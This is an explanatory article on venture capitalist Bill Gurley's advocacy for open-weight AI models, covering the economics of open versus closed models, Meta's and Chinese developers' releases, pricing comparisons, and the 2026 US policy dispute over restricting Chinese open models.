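# Bill Gurley's defense of open-source and open-weight AI models

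## Who Bill Gurley is and what he has said about open AI models

Bill Gurley (born 1966) is an American venture capitalist who has repeatedly and publicly defended AI models that anyone can download. He was a general partner at Benchmark, a Silicon Valley firm, for more than 25 years, and his investments there included Uber, Grubhub and Zillow. Benchmark also backed companies built on open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. It was an early investor in Red Hat, the leading commercial distributor of the Linux operating system, and later backed the database company MySQL, the search company Elastic and the data-streaming company Confluent. Sun bought MySQL for $1 billion, and IBM completed an $11 billion purchase of Confluent in March 2026. Gurley lists these open-source investments in *From Open Source Software to Open Source Strategy*, a May 2026 essay published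 by his own P3 Institute, which is the fullest account of his views.

Gurley believes that downloadable models keep a few companies from controlling AI, and that calls to restrict these models mostly protect those companies. He is a venture capitalist, and Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, pointed out that venture capitalists might gain if the AI startups they fund can better challenge the leading companies. But Gurley was enthusiastic about open source long before the current AI industry existed, and he has remained so as the best downloadable models have gone from being American to being Chinese.

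### What "open" means for an AI model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and instructions for doing arithmetic on them. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well, and the resulting weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can therefore run the model.

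Running a large AI model no longer requires a building full of computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model that has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at each step. Two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the whole model, with a little over one byte of memory per parameter.

Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately, without a company metering their use or seeing their questions. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on new data to change its behavior, and keep the altered version. If a hosting company raises its prices, they can move the same model to another host. The developer gives up most of its control, because it cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them.

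With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers, and customers send requests and receive answers. This lets the developer set the price, refuse a customer, watch for abuse or retire the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both took this approach, as Fortune (2025) explained when the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled investors by releasing the weights of its R1 model.

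Fortune used "open-source" in the usual loose sense when it described DeepSeek, adding that the company had not released R1's training data. Strictly, an open-source AI model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its data for an outsider to study and rebuild it, while an open-weight model need only come with its weights. Very few well-known models are open-source in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for a data recipe, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied one. Mozilla also describes a fuller release by a Swiss public consortium, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

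In the P3 Institute essay, Gurley explains that "open source" in AI "is not quite the same thing as in software", that open weights are the layer that matters most at present, and that they are mostly what he means by the open ecosystem. He then treats the distinction as a matter of terminology and says the competitive dynamics are the same. That is plausible for prices and bargaining power, since a customer who can run a model without its maker's permission has an alternative whether or not the training data is public. It is less plausible for his claims about quality and security, because those rest on many people reading the code and finding its faults, and nobody can do that with 816 billion numbers.

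### His statements since 1999

Gurley's first known statement on the subject is "The Rising Impact of Open Source", a column of July 12, 1999, in his series Above the Crowd. He ranked open source alongside Henry Ford's assembly line as a method of production and told readers it was here to stay. Techdirt's *Bill Gurley on Open Source*, a notice by a regular reader of the series, called the column worth reading but complained that most people already knew its points. Gurley also suggested in the column that companies might find open source "more of a defensive weapon than an offensive one", and 27 years later he made that idea central to his account of why large companies give technology away.

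He applied the view to AI in September 2023, in a talk at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles titled "2,851 Miles", after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington. Most of the talk was about regulatory capture, in which rules meant to serve the public come to serve an industry's leading firms. Near the end he accused the leading AI companies of spreading "a negative open-source message" because they knew open source was their biggest threat. According to Mollman, he also called Meta's Llama 2, then one of the leading open models, "super interesting".

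That phrase is warm, but it is easy to read too much into it. The investors Marc Andreessen, Paul Graham and Reid Hoffman went further and signed a public statement of support for Llama 2, but Mollman does not name Gurley among the signers.

On March 7, 2024, Gurley and his fellow investor Brad Gerstner discussed open and closed models on their podcast, BG2. Shortform's *Ep4. Tesla FSD 12, Imitation Learning Models* summarizes the conversation, but it garbles the name of the French developer Mistral and once calls Gerstner "Lou", so it is more reliable for the general points than for the exact wording. Gurley doubted that better performance would set OpenAI and Anthropic apart for long if developers could get something cheaper. He pointed to startups that host open models and tailor them to customers. He also thought academics trusted open models more because they could see how they work,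 and he worried about talk of making open source illegal.

Gurley wrote in a social media post that the world is better off if the most disruptive language model is "foreign & open-source vs domestic & proprietary". Quotewise reproduces the text without a date. A guess is that he wrote it in the weeks after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when the disruptive model was foreign and open. He then lists eight advantages, with safety first and security second, ahead of free speech, innovation, startups and cost, but gives no reasons for any of them. Putting safety first is striking because many safety researchers consider the open release of very capable models a danger in itself.

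In March 2025, Gurley posted that American AI firms should spend all their time on innovation instead of "hanging out in DC begging for protection from competition". Malik, a writer and investor who quoted the post, took it as a response to OpenAI and Anthropic lobbying for controls on their Chinese competitors.

The May 2026 essay is much longer and more systematic, and is mainly about business strategy. Gurley uses the term Open Source Strategy for releasing or backing open technology in order to weaken a stronger rival or lower the price of something a company must buy. He works through six cases, including Google's Android phone software and Meta's open designs for data center hardware, then urges carmakers at length to build self-driving software together. He turns last to AI, which he treats as a second contest still under way. He presents open-weight models as the main check on two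 or three closed companies, and warns that those companies could use fears about national security to have the competition outlawed.

He continued to discuss the subject through the spring. On May 29 he was a guest on the All-In podcast. The episode's chapter list (All-In, 2026) includes about twenty minutes on AI sovereignty, privacy and whether an "open-source crackdown" was coming, just after a discussion of Anthropic's view of its own models. In Tom Bilyeu's interview *Bill Gurley* (2026), released two days later, he called open source the most underestimated force in technology and suggested that patents may be obsolete.

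In July 2026 he made the case to a general audience in a Washington Post opinion piece. By then the threat he had warned about in May was close. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, written that month, describes an administration weighing limits on American access to open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. It was reportedly considering trade block-lists, security warnings and a possible executive order. Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote in the introduction to the September edition of Mozilla's report that the government had debated a ban and decided against it.

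### From Llama to Chinese models, and Meta's return

The models Gurley was defending changed between the 2023 talk and the 2026 essay. In 2023 the obvious example of an open model came from Meta, one of the largest American companies, and supporting it meant backing one American approach against another. In the May 2026 P3 Institute essay, he wrote that Meta "is no longer a reliable Western open-frontier player". The frontier here means the highest capability available at the time.

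His reasons began with Llama 4's disappointing launch in 2025 and Meta's decision to shelve Behemoth, the largest model planned for that family. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, confirmed that the company would not openly release models capable of superintelligence. Then in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first closed model near the frontier. Gurley noted that Zuckerberg's manifesto from two years earlier, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", now "reads very differently".

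He found nobody in the West to take Meta's place. Mistral came closest, but he put its largest model a tier below the frontier. Google released its small Gemma models openly but kept Gemini closed. The lead in open weights had passed to Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM, and he quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreeing. American companies were already building on these models. Anysphere based a model for its coding tool Cursor on Kimi, and Airbnb ran its customer service agent on Qwen.

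His principle had not changed, but it had become harder for Americans to accept. In 2023, an American reader could support open models without thinking about China. By 2026, the same reader had to accept that the strongest open models came from companies in a rival state, and that Washington should leave them alone. Gurley does not seem entirely comfortable with this. In the post about foreign and open models, he treats a foreign winner as good for the world, but in the essay he warns that without a serious Western contender, most of humanity will run on Chinese models by 2030 and the United States will end up isolated. These views are consistent if he prefers an open Western model first, an open Chinese model second, and a closed American monopoly last. He has not stated that ranking, but it is the most natural reading of the two pieces.

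Meta then partly reversed its closed course. On August 10, 2026, it released Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). *Meta to release new AI model's weights* (Sunil, 2026) described the announcement as Zuckerberg strengthening the company's open-source strategy, with more weights to follow. Meta released those weights on October 15 as Muse Spark Open, but with conditions (Chen, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, 2026).

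The conditions are in the license. Meta describes "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model free of charge. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, went through the terms and was unimpressed:

- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- A company that deploys the model and makes more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate license.
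- Users must accept a policy on what they may do with the model, which by itself rules out calling it open source in the strict sense.
- The same terms cover modified versions and the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on them.

Lambert, who follows open models closely in the newsletter Interconnects, expects many developers to ignore the license and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

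Lambert judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", though it still trailed the best Chinese releases, GLM-5.3 from August and Kimi K3 from July. He estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had shrunk by roughly half. Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American startup Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one.

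One of Gurley's claims from May is now out of date. Meta has not abandoned open weights, and customers now have an American open model of the kind he thought was missing, though it is slightly behind the best models. His broader description was still more accurate in mid-October. China still led, and Meta was still keeping its best work closed. Days before it released Muse Spark Open, it unveiled Muse Wonder, a stronger model whose weights it withheld. Lambert thinks the open model is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, released after Meta had already moved on to version 1.3. Meta is hard to call reliable in the sense Gurley meant, because it released nothing comparable in the spring and then released an older model under a restrictive license.

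## Open models as competition for the leading AI companies

Gurley's economic argument starts with the very large profits that investors expect the leading AI companies to make. Expected profits attract rivals, but a rival that is several months behind will struggle to sell a weaker version of the leader's product. It can give its model away instead. Once the rival has paid for training, giving the model away costs it little, because few customers would have bought it anyway, and makes it harder for the leader to charge a high price. Customers who can run a good model themselves, or pay any hosting company to run it, can leave a supplier whose terms they dislike. The supplier then has to charge less or stay far enough ahead to justify a higher price, which benefits even the customers who stay.

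In the P3 Institute essay, Gurley calls the leader's advantage "supplier power", business theorist Michael Porter's term for a seller's ability to dictate terms to companies that depend on it. Amazon is his example of a company that escaped it. He writes that Amazon won in cloud computing because open source had already made the components cheap and no supplier could force it to pay license fees. In 2000, he says, most people would have expected IBM, HP or Intel to lead because they owned the underlying technology.

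Gurley applied the same reasoning to AI in his July 2026 opinion piece. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* quotes him as saying that nearly everyone in the AI economy has a reason to prefer an open foundation except Anthropic and OpenAI, "whose fortunes depend on keeping it closed".

### Android and Kubernetes

Gurley's best-known example of Open Source Strategy is Android. In 2007 and 2008 the iPhone was growing so fast that phone makers and carriers feared Apple would control their whole industry. Google was worried too, because it already paid Apple heavily to be the iPhone's default search engine. It therefore offered the rest of the industry a free operating system and organized an alliance around it that included Samsung, Motorola, HTC and T-Mobile. Android now runs on about 73% of the world's phones. Gurley thinks Android was valuable mainly because it protected Google's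 search business, which it did before earning any money itself.

He also reports that Google later took back control. Phone makers that wanted Google's Maps, Gmail, YouTube or app store had to ship a version of Android that Google approved. The alliance had no neutral body to stop this. Gurley calls its members' hope that no single company would control Android "misplaced".

Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across many servers and keeps them running, avoided that problem. Google released it in 2014, when Amazon dominated cloud computing and customers who had built on Amazon's services found it hard to leave. The following year Google gave Kubernetes to a foundation that is now part of the Linux Foundation, and it became the standard way to run software on any company's cloud. Amazon had to support it because customers demanded it.

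Gurley says Google used Kubernetes to neutralize Amazon's dominance, but he also calls Amazon the clear leader in cloud computing, with sales running at $142 billion a year. This suggests Kubernetes had a more modest effect. It made leaving Amazon easier, but most customers stayed. If AI follows the same pattern, open models will improve the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offer without displacing either company.

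Open-weight models are more vulnerable than Kubernetes to the kind of reversal that happened with Android. Many companies can share the work of writing Kubernetes, so a foundation can run it. But a single company usually pays to train a model and decides whether to release the weights of the next one. Meta stopped releasing weights for a time. Alibaba has also withheld the weights of some models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's service.

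The best reply is that a developer cannot take back what it has already released. Chinese phone makers kept building on Android without Google's apps, and a company running Qwen can keep running it whatever Alibaba does next. But a model that nobody updates falls behind within months, so the company will eventually want a newer one. Gurley's argument therefore depends on several developers releasing open models at any time, so that customers can switch when one stops.

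### What open weights give their users

Gurley lists three benefits of open weights. The first is that users avoid lock-in (dependence on a single supplier). Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* describes how Anthropic cut the coding tool Windsurf off from Claude in mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf's access to an open-weight model running on Windsurf's own servers.

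Developers of open models can raise prices too. Mozilla records the first such increase on August 16, 2026, when DeepSeek raised its list price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. But DeepSeek's customers can switch to another host that offers the same model, whereas Anthropic decides who may offer Claude.

The second benefit is academic research. Without open weights, Gurley argues, universities must rent the best models at commercial rates or study weaker ones that nobody uses. Open weights also let researchers look inside a model and change it, which a paid service rarely allows. Researchers still need hardware, however, and a university group with one chip is still studying a second-tier model. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open model that fits on a single AI chip scored 23 points below the top score on a widely used index, and the best that fits on one server scored ten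 points below.

The third benefit is that startups and solo developers get good models at affordable prices. This benefit is the easiest to check because it depends on the quality and cost of the open models.

### How far behind the open models are

Open models trail the best closed ones by roughly two to six months. On Epoch AI's capability score, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

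*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures. For each open model, it counts the days from when a public closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3 only because another 29 days had passed.

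These figures show no steady trend. They probably understate the gap because, as Raschka notes, the closed companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

An average also hides large differences between tasks. PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of Moonshot's announcement, reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of command-line work, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On a test of rebuilding whole programs, it scored 31.5, against 65.0 for a closed model. A company that wants to hand a large software project to an AI system will notice that second gap, though one that wants help with routine requests may never do so.

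In *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win*, Lorica (2026) argues that open models only need to be good enough, because closed models' lead of about four months matters less when a cheaper model can already do the job. Lorica admits a bias toward open source, but the argument holds for most everyday work. It is weaker for the hardest work, where customers may pay a great deal for a model that succeeds slightly more often.

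### What a company would pay

AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads (input) or writes (output). Suppose a company uses a billion tokens a month, 900 million input and 100 million output. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists the price of Anthropic's best general model as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The input would cost $7,200 and the output $4,000, for a monthly bill of $11,200.

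Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 and $10, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, who notes that this is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. TrustList's *Ergo* lists Amazon's new open model at $1 and $3. Without discounts for repeated input, the same month's work would cost:

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Monthly bill |
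|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8 / $40 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4 / $20 | $5,600 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | $2 / $10 | $2,800 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $2 / $10 | $2,800 |
| Amazon Ergo | Open | $1 / $3 | $1,200 |

Switching from Fable 5.2 to Kimi would cut the bill by three quarters, though Kimi tends to produce more text. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model produced 150 million tokens on a standard set of tests, against a median of 87 million for comparable models. If the company's output grew in the same proportion, the Kimi bill would rise to about $3,500.

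Self-hosting would probably cost this company more than Amazon's service, which costs $1,200 for the month, or about $1.64 an hour. Ergo's weights take up at least 626 gigabytes, which would fill about eight AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. To match Amazon's price, the company would have to rent each chip for around 20 cents an hour, far below the usual price, and spend nothing on engineers. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon has optimized Ergo for its own chips, and that it is unclear how easily others will be able to run it at first. Companies that use a hundred times as many tokens, or that cannot send their data to an outside host, would have a much better case for their own hardware. For everyone else, the main protection is being able to choose between hosts.

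It is harder to say how much open models have lowered the prices of closed ones. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open models can set prices without winning market share. Anthropic cut the price of its top model by 20% on November 9, five days after Moonshot released Kimi's weights, but the timing alone does not prove a connection. Closed companies also undercut each other. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* describes a price war in July 2026 that Meta joined with a model whose weights it had not released.

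Open models are not always much cheaper than closed ones. Tunguz, an investor who compared prices that month, found that the median open model near the frontier cost about 15% less than GPT-5.2, although the cheapest cost about 90% less. Open models probably limit what anyone can charge for abilities that were at the frontier a few months ago, but Anthropic can still charge four times Kimi's price for its newest models.

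### Who uses them

Gurley gives two examples of companies that have adopted open models: Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. Both could afford closed models but chose open ones for at least some of their work, as one would expect if his argument is right. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "very good" and "fast and cheap".

In a survey of developers that Mozilla published in September, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and 50% used both. In August, DeepSeek became the most-used provider on OpenRouter by number of requests. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many companies' models, so its users are probably more willing than most developers to try new ones.

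People began using open models for serious work only fairly recently. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the alarm it caused in January 2025, but they consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

Mozilla found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and blamed the tools around the models more than the models themselves. Developers complained most about computing costs (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%), while 17% said the models were not good enough. Companies that sell closed models handle much of this work as part of the service. A company without the staff to run an open model has to find a host that can run it well, so switching is harder than Gurley implies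 when he mentions the lack of lock-in.

### Who pays for the next open model

Training a model costs money even if its weights are released for free. Thousands of contributors share the costs of Linux, but only a few companies can afford to train a model near the frontier, and Axios notes that they have fewer ways to earn the money back if they give the model away.

But followers can spend much less than leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Open Source Strategy also explains why some companies will keep paying. Amazon rents out computers, so it gains when models are cheap and plentiful, just as Google gained from cheap phones.

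Critics reply that followers save money by copying, and that some open models were distilled from closed ones. If a laboratory trains its model on answers from Claude or GPT, the leaders are paying for part of its research, and they could slow it down by detecting and blocking the copying. But copying probably isn't the whole explanation. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training rewards its successes. In Amazon's (2026) run of DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Kimi scored 77.9 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. A model trained only to imitate would rarely beat the models it imitated. Customers benefit from the lower price either way, but distillation makes it harder to treat open models as fully independent competitors.

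Distillation also strengthens a broader objection from Dean Ball of OpenAI, who argues that open models deter investment and lead to AI provided by the state. If rivals can match a new model within four months and give theirs away, its developer has about four months to recover the cost of training. Investors might eventually refuse to fund new models, leaving only governments willing to pay for them.

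Ball works for one of the companies that open models undercut, and Gurley comes from a firm that invested in open source, but neither interest settles the question. So far, open models have not deterred investors. Patience reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter, and that the company made an adjusted profit. Kimi K3 was available at the time for a fraction of the price. Ball's concern would be much more pressing if the gap shrank from months to weeks. He can also point to China, where, as Gurley himself stresses, two consecutive Five-Year Plans have backed open-source AI.

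A 2022 email also complicates Gurley's side of the argument. In it, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considered releasing an open model to discourage rivals. This supports Gurley's claim that companies use open releases to hurt competitors, but he describes it mainly as a tactic of companies that are behind. A leader can also give away a second-best model so that newcomers have nothing to sell and investors have less reason to fund them.

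The best reply is that this only works if the free model is better than anything the newcomers can make. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. It scored 141 on Epoch AI's measure, while GPT-5, released two days later, scored 150. Alibaba already had an open model that scored 146, and the Chinese laboratories kept releasing new ones.

### Western developers and the 2030 forecast

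In May 2026 Gurley wrote that there was "no credible Western open frontier player". He predicted that if none appeared, the only open models able to run whole economies in 2030 would be Chinese. If the US government then restricted those models, he expected Americans to be left with two or three closed suppliers, while about six billion people elsewhere chose Chinese models that were free, capable and safe from American embargoes.

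By July Gurley was more optimistic and wrote that the open frontier was "no longer just a Chinese story". Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had just released its first model with open weights. His claim was a little premature, since Chinese models still dominated the open rankings in October.

Gurley's July statement looks better supported now. Mistral has released Large 4, and Amazon, which he had called "the most curiously absent" of the large cloud companies, released Ergo on December 1. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 177 days behind the leading closed models on December 3, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

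In Amazon's own tests, Ergo scored 65.4 on software tasks drawn from the company's businesses and kept out of training, ahead of Kimi at 58.6 and Mistral Large 4 at 39.4 but well behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 85.3. It did worse than Kimi on a public test of scientific work, scoring 21.3 to Kimi's 35.7, while GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9. The West now has credible open developers, meaning rich companies whose models are useful for real work, but none has caught up with the best Chinese laboratory overall.

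The forecast is therefore less likely to come true than it was in May, especially since the US government considered a ban and decided against it. It is still possible. Of the ten models that handled the most tokens on OpenRouter in August, eight had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese. But most people use AI through an app and never choose a model, so developers' choices don't reliably predict what six billion people will use.

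Gurley's forecast is also in some tension with the first benefit he claims. If open weights free users from the developer, a Brazilian bank running Qwen on its own servers does not depend on Alibaba the way it would depend on OpenAI. The bank would still rely on China for the next version, and American companies would lose its business. Both effects are good reasons for the United States to want open models of its own, but they are less severe than the isolation he predicts.

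## Safety rules as protection for incumbents

Open models can hold prices down only where people may legally use them. Gurley thinks the leading AI companies know this, and that they warn governments about open models in order to get rid of a competitor. His argument has four steps:

1. Regulation usually ends up serving an industry's leading firms.
2. Open models are the biggest threat to the leading AI companies.
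3. Those companies tell governments that open models are dangerous.
4. Governments should therefore discount the warnings and refuse to restrict open models.

The first three steps come from the 2023 talk that Mollman reported. The fourth comes from the P3 Institute essay, where Gurley advised policymakers to be "very careful which arguments you accept and from whom".

He was blunter in the July 2026 Washington Post piece. OODA Loop's *Open models for AI were inevitable* reproduces its opening, where he wrote that treating open models as "a danger to be licensed and contained is a category error". He meant that companies release models to compete, and that a regulator who treats a release as a threat has misunderstood it. But a product released to compete can still be dangerous. Regulators test a cheap new drug even though it competes with an expensive one. Gurley's case against licensing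 therefore has to depend on who would benefit from the rules and whether the danger is real.

### City wi-fi in Pennsylvania

Gurley took the idea that regulation serves the regulated from George Stigler, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1982. Stigler held that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that a rule that keeps out competitors is worth a great deal to a few firms, which will pay lobbyists to get it, but costs each customer too little to be worth fighting.

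Gurley's example from his own career was Tropos Networks, a Benchmark investment that made equipment for citywide wi-fi. He said hundreds of mayors were excited about offering free wi-fi downtown. When Philadelphia took up the idea, Verizon and Comcast used lobbyists to push bills through the Pennsylvania legislature that protected them from newcomers like Tropos. Similar rules soon spread to other states.

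The Pennsylvania law, passed in 2004, stopped cities from charging for broadband unless the local phone company had declined to provide it. It seems to have helped only the phone companies. But Philadelphia won an exemption, and its network still failed a few years later because the company building it could not make it profitable. The case is good evidence that incumbents write rules in their own favor, but weaker evidence that those rules decide which products survive.

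Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who teaches startup founders, replied to the talk in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*. He agreed that regulatory capture stifles innovation, but objected to Gurley's closing line, that Silicon Valley succeeded because it was so far from Washington. Blank thought this was bad advice for startups in regulated markets, which in his view need a lobbying strategy from their first day. He pointed out that Uber had beaten local taxi rules while Gurley sat on its board.

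Blank sided with Gurley on AI. He recalled that AT&T argued in 1921 that telephone service was a natural monopoly, and that the government then protected the company's monopoly for 63 years. He suspected that the AI incumbents had gone to Congress for the same reason, to lock in their lead.

A different reply is that regulated industries can stay competitive. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, observed that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, though each must follow food safety and labor rules. He conceded that big chains probably find those rules easier to follow, but argued that the public is still better off with them. The comparison is generous to regulators, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a model near the frontier, which only a handful of companies do. If a rule drove out two or three open developers,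 customers would notice. But Kahn is right that helping large firms is a drawback to weigh against a rule's benefits, and doesn't by itself make the rule a bad one.

### What the companies asked for before 2026

In 2023, Gurley's main evidence was a newspaper headline about Sam Altman urging the Senate to regulate AI. At the hearing that May, Altman proposed that a new agency license the most capable models. He also told lawmakers, "We don't wanna slow down open-source efforts", then added, "We still need them to comply with things." Gurley opposes this kind of licensing, though Altman proposed it for powerful models in general rather than open ones in particular.

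The companies' submissions to the White House in March 2025 differed more than Gurley's complaint about "begging for protection" suggested. OpenAI called DeepSeek state-controlled and proposed that the United States and its closest allies bar Chinese models that threatened users' privacy and security. That request fits his account well, since it would have removed a competitor's product from the market. Anthropic asked mainly for tighter chip export controls and government testing of models for national security risks. Chip controls would also slow Chinese competitors, but they would not stop an American company from using a model that had already been released.

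In April 2026, Anysphere and Airbnb received letters from two House committees, which wanted to know how the companies were using Chinese models. Gurley cited the letters in the May essay as another sign of the strategy, but he gave no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic had prompted them. The letters do show that some members of Congress were already pressuring companies that chose Chinese models for their price and performance.

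### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish its weights on July 27. Four days after the launch, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the government might ban the leading Chinese models. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, officials had been exploring sanctions and security warnings since 2025, along with an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American companies that host the models.

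The Commerce Department had reportedly drafted rules in the summer of 2025, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them. Kimi K3's release and changes in the White House staff helped supporters of restrictions regain influence.

The evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic asked for a ban is thin. Lawfare cited one anonymous source, described by Axios as close to the administration, who said that leading AI labs or their allies were lobbying for one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made clear on July 23 that he did not support a ban, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). But both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. OpenAI wanted a "national framework" for evaluating new models but had not explained how it would work. Gurley's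 answer that week was "we need to let the free market work", quoted in *AI is just software* (Albergotti, 2026).

On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signers made much the same economic case as Gurley and also argued that openness can improve security. They asked the government to pay for computing and shared training resources and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also asked the government to treat distillation as a normal technique and deal with unlawful copying separately.

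The letter started with 25 signers and soon had more than 200, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. OpenAI and Google signed the day after the letter appeared. Foundation Capital, a venture firm, was unimpressed by OpenAI's signature because it thought the company gave up very little by signing. By August, Amazon had signed too, and Anthropic was the only leading American developer that hadn't.

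Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position on July 27. He denied that it had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that banning American businesses from using these models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead called for keeping powerful chips from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

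The administration did not impose a ban. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that, even before Amodei's statement, the administration had accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models while saying that it supported open weights in general. The voluntary testing framework that the White House issued in August did not cover open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, attributed the change of course to the outcry from Silicon Valley. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government had still not put the Chinese developers on a trade blacklist.

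Stigler's reasoning helps explain this result. He expected that a few firms with a lot to gain would defeat a public whose members each had little to lose. This time the other side included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which also had a lot to gain and could afford just as many lobbyists. Capture was easier in Pennsylvania, where Verizon and Comcast faced a startup and some mayors.

Officials have kept looking for milder measures. In November, Reuters reported that they were considering requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

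Congress could still create the licensing that Gurley opposes. In December 2026, the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals, none of them law, that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Such a rule would burden open-weight models more even if it treated every model alike. Nobody can recall released weights, so a cautious regulator would be more hesitant to approve them than a closed model, which it could later order off the market.

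### Whether mandatory testing would favor closed companies

Critics thought Anthropic's proposals would have the same effect as a ban on open-weight models. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accused the company of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good", and Foundation Capital thought the three measures together came close to a ban.

Amodei's defense, which Kahn reported in August, was that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most capable models. These exemptions would protect a university or a young startup, but probably not Kimi K3 or any other open model near the frontier, which are the models most likely to take customers from Anthropic.

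The effect of testing also depends on what a developer must do to pass. Suppose that an open model and a closed one face the same test, and both know enough to help someone make a dangerous virus. The closed developer can pass by showing that its filters and monitoring catch such requests. The open developer cannot rely on either, because users can remove the filters and run the model in private. It would have to make its model less knowledgeable to pass.

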